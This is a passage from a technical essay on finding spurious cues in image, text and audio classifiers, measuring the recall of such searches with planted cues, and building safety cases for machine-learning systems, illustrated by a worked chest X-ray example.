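On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including word overlap and negation, which earlier research had already identified as cues. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. A search using only statistics would have reported this pattern as a cue, because it was strongly associated with contradiction (odds ratio 10).

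On two collections of film reviews used for sentiment recognition, the edits confirmed no cues. UNMASK had selected ten patterns in each collection, mostly words that express sentiment, but only five in one and eight in the other appeared often enough to test. The result comes from one network trained once per collection. It is still useful for assessing the test, which has no placebo edits. A fall in probability could therefore come partly from the rewriting itself, but on the reviews the rewriting lowered probabilities by less than 0.01 on average.

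On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, UNMASK's rules recovered six of the eight identities that define the benchmark's groups, missing "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava used the rules as group labels to retrain the last layer, which raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. This is about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reported with hand-labelled groups. The ten single words most closely associated with the labels were all insults, so listing them recovered none of the identities.

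The edits that removed several patterns at once confirmed all ten CivilComments patterns, including derogatory language, which many people would call a core feature of a toxic comment. The edits can show that a model uses a pattern, but someone still has to decide whether the model should use it.

### Starting from the model's mistakes

For each class, Alavi's search looks for cues by comparing held-out images that a model misclassifies or nearly misclassifies with the training images that it classifies most confidently. Other models describe both sets and list differences in the setting, such as "a forested environment", but not in the object itself. The search then edits each listed feature out of images in one set and into images in the other, and measures how much the model's score changes.

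A model's mistakes can reveal the cues it relies on. On Waterbirds, 93% of the difficult landbird images had a water background, compared with almost none of those classified confidently. The search identified the background on Waterbirds, both cues on UrbanCars and gender on CelebA. On bird photographs with two cues, one run found the watermark only in its second round, after training had removed the network's reliance on the background. Judged by a list of keywords fixed in advance, the first full run found the cues on two of five data sets, or four if plurals such as "watermarks" counted.

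These successes are weaker evidence of discovery than they seem. The best results came from using a language model to match each suggestion to a short list of edits already known to suit the benchmarks, such as swapping the background or removing a watermark. Suggestions that matched none of them went untested. The original test confirmed all 89 first-round suggestions it could check, so there was not yet any evidence that it could reject one.

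The original test compared each edit only with slight changes in brightness and blur. Alavi later tightened this lenient standard by adding placebo edits of the same kind as the edit being tested. Under the original standard, 9 of 28 repeat tests in later rounds of the search still confirmed cues that the network had since been trained to ignore. Under the stricter standard, none did, and the first round still confirmed the same cues as before.

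On CelebA, the search named the right cue, "a man", which passed the test in one run, but an automatic audit rejected it because 11 of 33 edits seemed to change the person's hair colour or identity. That run kept only "a beard" and a sports stadium, and the other two runs kept nothing. This helps explain why training on generated edits did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA. A report on a search should therefore list the cues that a good edit ruled out separately from those that nobody managed to edit.

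This kind of search also needs the model to make mistakes. In the harder version of Spawrious, each breed of dog appeared in two places in the training photographs, and the held-out photographs came from the same places. The network made at most five mistakes per breed on the held-out photographs, and the difficult and easy images showed the two places about equally often. The search kept four suggestions, including whether the dog was running or standing, and none of them matched the keywords for the location. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that searches inside the network instead. It splits internal activations into separate concepts, uses gradients to identify suspicious ones, and suppresses them to see what changes.

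### Measuring a search with planted cues

When a search finds no cues, the strength of that evidence depends on the search's *recall*, the share of existing cues it would find. To measure recall, a tester can train models on data with planted cues, check that each model learned its cue, and count how many of those cues the search finds. The searchers should not know which cues the tester planted.

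Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, ran such a test for methods that look for *blindspots*, recognisable kinds of image on which a model does much worse. The groups in which a cue misleads the model are typical blindspots. The researchers drew simple images of coloured shapes and trained networks to detect whether a square was present. To create a blindspot, they mislabelled all training images of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. They also planted blindspots in COCO photographs. For the drawings, each method could return ten sets of images, and a blindspot counted as found if the sets that lay mostly within it covered at least 80% of it. For the photographs, the researchers lowered this threshold to 50%.

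| Search method | Blindspots found in drawings | Blindspots found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot (the researchers' own) | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, even with the more lenient threshold, and their ranking changed, so recall on simple images is a poor guide to recall on real ones. Recall also fell as the number of blindspots in a model grew, and most methods were worse at finding narrowly defined ones. In the drawings, all four had more trouble finding blindspots that depended on the square's position.

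Low recall also means that finding one problem doesn't show that the search has found them all. If a model has three blindspots and a search has an independent 48% chance of finding each, it will find all three only 11% of the time and miss all three 14% of the time.

In the experiments with photographs, only 65 of 90 models learned all their intended blindspots, and Plumb and colleagues excluded the other 25. Had they kept those models, the searches would have appeared to miss blindspots that the models did not have.

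Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, planted cues more naturally, by training classifiers on real recordings chosen so that one sound accompanied another, such as applause with laughter. Their search finds the moments in a recording that most affect the classifier's output, has six audio-language models describe those moments, and keeps descriptions on which at least three agree. In the table, recall is the share of a class that the model recognises, averaged over the target sound and all other sounds.

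| Target and planted cue | Recall with cue | Recall without cue | Relevant description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The dog classifier showed no sign of having learned its planted cue, a clock, and the search correctly did not report one. The search also reported none of the planted cues for five classifiers trained on recordings without them. It clearly named three of the four cues that classifiers did learn. It did not clearly name wind, even though removing wind lowered recall more than removing laughter or male speech did. The search's success therefore depended on the kind of sound as well as on how strongly the classifier relied on it. With only four learned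 cues, the 95% Wilson interval for the search's success rate runs from 30% to 95%, so a useful test needs many more learned cues.

A good test would plant local objects, textures, position cues and diffuse properties such as blur, each at several strengths and sometimes in combination, and report the results by type. In an invented example, a search finds 18 of 20 planted objects and 4 of 20 diffuse cues. Its overall recall of 55% lies outside the confidence intervals for both types, which are 70% to 97% for objects and 8% to 42% for diffuse cues.

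Planted cues may still be easier to find than natural ones. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blindspots made with wrong labels resemble those that arise naturally. Testers can also plant only cues they have thought of and can control, which favours cues that people can already name. Selecting real recordings, as Bolaños and colleagues did, avoids artificial traces but not this bias. Testers can also rerun a search on models that rely on natural cues found by other means, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but these are still cues that someone managed to find.

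### When a search finds nothing

Most of these searches can miss a diffuse or invisible cue. People who inspect a neuron's heat map look for a pattern in some part of the image, so they can miss sharpness, which has no location. An object detector can't draw a box around sunlight. UNMASK cannot find cues such as topic or style that do not reduce to a simple rule, and a captioning model is unlikely to mention a slight difference in contrast between two scanners. Clustering attribution maps has a similar weakness. If several of these searches find nothing, their agreement adds little evidence, because they tend to miss the same cues.

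Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two steps of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing models that score answers. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns was significantly associated with the preferred answer. They say they cannot tell whether this part has no surface cues or only cues their rules could not express.

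A developer whose search found nothing can still make a limited claim, which should state the type of cue, the strength of reliance that the search could detect, and the measured recall. For an image model, it might read: "We tested 400 objects and backgrounds that a language model proposed and a detector could find in at least 100 images of the class. None changed accuracy by more than 10 points. The same search found 18 of 20 planted cues of this type and strength." The developer should add how many proposals went untested and why, and say that the search had low recall for diffuse cues such as lighting and sharpness.

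## Combining the evidence in a safety argument

A developer with good test results still has to explain why they show that the model is safe enough to use. Safety engineers usually do this with a *safety case*. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a UK defence standard that defines it as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and other dangerous industries followed. Habli and colleagues also report two objections. Writing a safety case can become an exercise in producing paperwork, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006, and there is little robust evidence that regulating by safety case works.

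A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence establishes facts that bear on the claim, and an argument explains why those facts support it. For the X-ray classifier, the claim might be that the metal token does not affect the diagnosis, and the evidence might be a set of images with and without the token. The argument has to explain why those images represent the ones the hospital will take.

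### Where a claim of non-reliance belongs

A network that ignores the token can still miss pneumonia, so non-reliance does not establish safety. The claim matters because it helps extend a test result to other conditions. Suppose a network is wrong about 2% of X-rays in which signs of the hospital suggest the right diagnosis, and 30% of those in which they suggest the wrong one. If the misleading X-rays make up 1% of the test images, the overall error rate is 2.3%. At a new hospital where they make up 20%, it is 7.6%. Evidence that the network does not use those signs would be a reason to expect an error rate closer to 2.3% at the new hospital.

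*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how such a problem leads to harm. A cause, such as flawed training data, produces an insufficiency in the model. Certain inputs then turn the insufficiency into an error, and the error becomes a failure if nothing later in the system catches it. For the X-rays, the cause is a training set that pools hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia, and the insufficiency is that the network uses signs of which hospital an X-ray came from. The error is a low score for a patient with pneumonia at the hospital where the disease was rare. If the hospital uses the scores to decide which X-rays to read first, the failure is late treatment. Burton analyses a pedestrian detector and lists spurious correlations in the training data as a cause of false positives.

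Burton sorts the evidence for a safety case into four categories, and the checks in the previous sections fall into three of them:

- *Measured failure rate* includes tests of the whole system on representative inputs.
- *Evaluation of insufficiencies* includes accuracy by group, cue-changing tests and attribution maps.
- *Operation-time measures* catch errors in use, for example by rejecting images from an unknown scanner.
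- *Design-time measures* include balanced or altered training data.

Burton gives heat maps a supporting role, because methods that look inside a model may not measure anything that leads directly to errors.

A developer also needs a procedure for producing this evidence. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, has six stages. None of them is specifically about spurious features, but a claim of non-reliance has work for each:

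1. *Scoping*: state the network's purpose, its setting and the hazards it could contribute to, such as late treatment of pneumonia.
2. *Requirements*: turn the safety needs into measurable targets for performance and robustness. Non-reliance fits here as a robustness requirement that names the cues, their ranges and the tolerance.
3. *Data management*: write requirements for the data and check that the data meet them.
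4. *Model learning*: log the decisions made in training, including the choice of pretrained network.
5. *Verification*: test the model on data that the development team has not used. Group accuracy and cue-changing tests belong here.
6. *Deployment*: test the model on the equipment it will run on, and monitor it in use.

AMLAS's four criteria for data are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Balance concerns the number of examples in each class, and completeness concerns whether the relevant conditions appear in every class. A version of Waterbirds with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and both backgrounds in each class, would meet these two criteria even though the background still predicts the label 95% of the time. At the data stage, the developer should therefore add a requirement that limits the link between the spurious feature and the label, for example that the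 share of pneumonia cases must differ by no more than one percentage point between hospitals.

### What standards and regulators require

One current standard, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024), has requirements that come close to addressing spurious features, although it covers only road vehicles. Hawkins (2025) lists many of them in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* and applies them to a traffic-sign detector. Two of the listed requirements in effect cover spurious correlations, although the list does not name them. The first is that developers must look for insufficiencies in their data sets, find the root causes and work out whether these could violate a safety requirement. The second is that they must provide evidence for confidence in "the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A model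 that diagnoses pneumonia from a metal token would have such a property. Each test case also needs pass and fail criteria, so developers have to choose a tolerance.

Hawkins's example requires data for every viable combination of six conditions, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, which is hard to achieve. The listed values make 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 when crossed with the 43 classes of sign, but the data set contains only about 52,000 images. Although not every combination is viable, many groups must be tiny or empty. The example also uses synthetic images to make up for a shortage of rainy ones. These can add a new cue, so the record should give the number of synthetic images for each sign. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to the whole life of a data set, from collection and labelling to maintenance.

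ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a new series as projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* on general requirements. Both are therefore at an early stage. DIN, the German standards body, lists June 2026 as the start date for a related technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

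ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI in safety functions more generally. It describes risk factors, methods and processes. Its successor, TS 22440, has the same title and is still a draft. The comment period for Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. According to the scope DIN has published for Part 1, TS 22440 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Neither the scope of TR 5469 nor that of TS 22440 mentions spurious correlations.

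Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, note that the EU AI Act, World Health Organization guidelines and the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI devices all stress robustness, fairness and transparency. These aims are general, so developers must still choose the cues, tests and tolerances, and defend those choices.

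### A worked argument for the X-ray classifier

Suppose a network scores adult frontal chest X-rays at hospitals A, B and C so that radiologists can read the most urgent ones first. They still read every image, so the hazard is that a patient with pneumonia gets a low score and waits too long. All the results in this example are invented.

The developer makes one safety claim and two supporting claims:

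- *Safety*: the network flags at least 90% of pneumonia cases at each hospital, on both fixed and portable X-ray machines.
- *Token*: replacing or removing the metal token changes the predicted probability of pneumonia by no more than 0.05 in at least 99% of images.
- *Hospital*: the network does not use other signs of the hospital enough to push its detection rate below 90% when equipment or the mix of patients changes.

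For the safety claim, the developer tests six groups of pneumonia cases, one for each combination of hospital and machine type. Five groups pass. In the sixth, portable X-rays at hospital C, the network flags 31 of 33 cases. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 80% to 98%, so whether this group passes is unresolved.

For the token claim, the tester applies each kind of edit to one X-ray from each of 628 patients. At most two images per kind of edit exceed the tolerance, which is just enough to support the 99% figure with 95% confidence. Placebo edits have little effect, and positive controls fail the test, as expected.

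The hospital claim is harder to support, because no simple edit turns an X-ray from hospital A into one from hospital B. The developer trained the network on data with the same share of pneumonia at each hospital, so the hospital did not predict the disease in training. The network also flagged 182 of 190 pneumonia cases (96%, with an interval of 92% to 98%) at a fourth hospital, D.

An assessor can then look for weak points in the context, the evidence and the inference, a distinction made in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023). The context fails if the hospital starts to use the network on children. The evidence fails if nobody checked that the edits removed the token and left the lungs unchanged. The inference fails if the developer treats the token result as proof of the hospital claim, because most other parts of an X-ray can also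 identify the hospital.

Three doubts remain. The network may miss too many cases on portable X-rays at hospital C, it may use a cue that nobody listed, and data from only one outside hospital supports the hospital claim. The developer can deal with the first by barring the network's use on those X-rays until more cases are available. The other two remain in the safety case as open doubts, with the explanation that they are tolerable because radiologists read every image anyway.

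The table lists what an assessor can conclude from each check, and what to ask for.

| Check | What a pass rules out, at the stated confidence | What it leaves open | Record to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by group | Error rates above the limit in the listed groups | Weaker reliance, unlisted cues, groups too small for a verdict | Counts and intervals for every group; source of the cue labels; any use of the scores in training or model selection |
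| Changing the cue | Output changes above the tolerance for most edits of the tested kinds | Other cues, untested combinations, real changes that differ from the edits | Accepted and rejected edits; label audit; results for placebo edits and positive controls |
| Balanced or altered training data | A link between the listed cue and the label in that training run | Cues from earlier or later training, unlisted cues | Final counts of each cue value by label; checks on the edits; history of the pretrained network |
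| Attribution maps with controls | Reliance as strong and visible as in the positive controls | Diffuse cues, cues absent from the images, cues that look like disease | Method and settings; dated pass mark; scores of all controls; spread across images |
| Search for unlisted cues | Most strong cues of the types that the search finds reliably | Types with low or unknown recall | All candidates, including untested ones; recall for each type of planted cue |
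| Test at a new hospital | Poor performance at that hospital | Cues that work at both hospitals, hospitals that differ more | Reason for choosing the hospital; its equipment and share of cases; results before any retuning |

### How much a pass should count

As with clean attribution maps, a pass counts for more when models that rely on the cue rarely pass. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of comparable models rely on a cue. A cue-changing test passes 5% of the models that rely on it and 95% of those that don't. After a pass, the probability of reliance is

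(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.015 / 0.680, or about 2%.

Suppose a reviewer looks at attribution maps without controls, and passes 80% of the models that rely on the cue and 90% of those that do not.

| Check | Pass rate if the model relies on the cue | Pass rate if it does not | Probability of reliance after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the cue | 5% | 95% | 2% | 89% |
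| Inspecting maps | 80% | 90% | 28% | 46% |

Clean attribution maps hardly change the assessor's estimate of the probability that the model relies on the spurious feature. If the model has already passed the cue-changing test, clean maps lower that probability only from 2.2% to 2.0%. About 25 independent map inspections, all clean, would provide as much evidence as one pass on the cue-changing test.

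These results depend on the accuracy of the pass rates, and a developer needs many positive controls to establish a rate as low as 5%. If the test detects all of 20 positive controls, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is still 14%, and at that rate the probability of reliance after a pass is 6% instead of 2%. To lower the limit to 5%, the test must detect all of 59 controls, and the reliance in those controls must resemble what a real model might have. Burton and Herd point out that numerical measures of confidence in a safety argument depend on subjective judgement. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing checks than for supplying a figure such as 2% for a safety case.

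### Checks that share a weakness

The 5% pass rate applies only to models that rely on cues the test varies. Suppose that, of the 30% of models that rely on a spurious cue, 20 percentage points rely on a listed cue and 10 rely only on an unlisted one. The second group passes as often as models that rely on no spurious cue. One pass then lowers the probability of reliance to 13.6%, and passing a second test based on the same list lowers it to 12.6%. Further passes cannot bring it below 12.5%. An assessor who treated the two tests as independent and used the 5% for every kind of reliance would calculate a probability of 0.1% after both passes.

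Adding a different type of check does not help catch spurious features that were left off the list of suspects if the new check uses the same list. Group accuracy, token edits and the share of attribution on a token all depend on someone having thought of that token. Searching for other cues reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because data alone cannot show which features are spurious.

Running several checks on the same test images has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test set contains no images that would expose the reliance, perhaps because nobody collected portable X-rays. In that case, a model that relies on the cue would pass every check as easily as one that does not. Passing more checks on those images therefore cannot lower the probability of reliance below about 4%. Shared mistakes in the cue labels have the same effect, as does an image generator whose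 edits leave the real cue in place.

Confidence intervals don't measure any of these problems. Burton and Herd use a scale of uncertainty that runs from random variation, which statistics can measure, to ignorance of how the system and its surroundings work, where only qualitative judgement is possible. An unlisted cue belongs at the ignorance end. For each pair of checks, an assessor can ask which single mistake would let a faulty model pass both.

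### New hospitals, rare cases and monitoring

Data from new hospitals can expose a cue that nobody listed, if its link with the disease is different there. For a claim about hospitals in general, the sample size is the number of hospitals, not the number of X-rays. The 190 pneumonia cases at hospital D therefore give a narrow interval only for hospital D. If a model passes at three hospitals chosen at random, it could still fail at up to 63% of all hospitals, at 95% confidence. With ten hospitals, the limit is 26%. Most developers cannot test at dozens of hospitals, so they should choose ones that differ most from the training hospitals in equipment, patients and share of cases. The percentages above would then no longer apply, because they assume random selection, but the tests would be more likely to expose a problem. They would still miss a cue that predicts the disease at every hospital,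 as chest tubes might.

Deliberately collecting rare combinations often takes less work than sampling at random. In an archive like the NIH's, where 1.2% of the images showed pneumonia, a random sample would need about 2,900 X-rays to include 35 cases, the minimum for passing a 90% accuracy floor, but someone could find 35 directly by searching the diagnoses. Paterson and colleagues recommend that the data for final verification over-represent difficult but realistic cases, and that the people gathering them adopt an adversarial mindset. In Hawkins's approach, people outside the development team create the data set.

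Repeating rare images can weaken a correlation in the training data, but it can't replace collecting new images because it adds no patients to the test set. Müller and Berens balanced their training data by repeating examples of under-represented combinations, such as a disease label with a particular patient sex. The best models in their benchmark combined this balancing with training that separates features of the disease from features of the confounder.

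Monitoring covers changes after the tests. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which compares the model's performance in use with its safety requirements, from offline monitoring, which checks whether those requirements are still appropriate. Their example of offline monitoring is a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. In use, the system sometimes identified cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue, and the original analysis had not included this hazard.

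Monitoring can be slow to reveal reliance on a cue. A hospital that takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month, with pneumonia in 1.2% of them, sees about 12 cases a month and needs three months to collect 35. It should therefore also watch for changes it can detect within days, such as a new scanner, a new type of token or a jump in the share of images the network flags. The diagnoses it uses as correct labels should come from radiologists who have not seen the network's score, because their reports may otherwise repeat the network's mistakes.

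After any update to the model, the developer has to redo part of the safety argument. Burton and Herd require evidence that a change which improves one property of a model does not unacceptably worsen another. Retraining can also make the model rely on a spurious cue again, so the developer should repeat the altered-data and worst-group accuracy tests each time.

### Wording the claim

For the invented X-ray network, the evidence would justify a claim like this:

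> "We tested the network on adult frontal chest X-rays from hospitals A, B and C, excluding portable X-rays at C. In each group tested, the 95% interval for the share of pneumonia cases flagged lies above 90%. Replacing or removing the metal token changes the predicted probability by more than 0.05 in at most 1% of images, with 95% confidence for each kind of edit. The network also met the 90% target at one other hospital. We have not shown that it ignores all other signs of which hospital an image came from, and our search for unlisted cues had low recall for diffuse features such as contrast. Radiologists read every image, and we review the results for each hospital and machine every month."

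A developer with the same results might be tempted to write this instead:

> "The network passed worst-group, counterfactual and explainability tests. This proves that it diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs and does not use spurious features, so it is safe to use in any hospital."

The second version does not specify a cue or a tolerance, and it presents three checks that share a cue list as separate proofs. It also extends results from four hospitals to all hospitals and equates non-reliance with safety. It omits the portable X-rays at hospital C, where the network has not yet met the 90% target.
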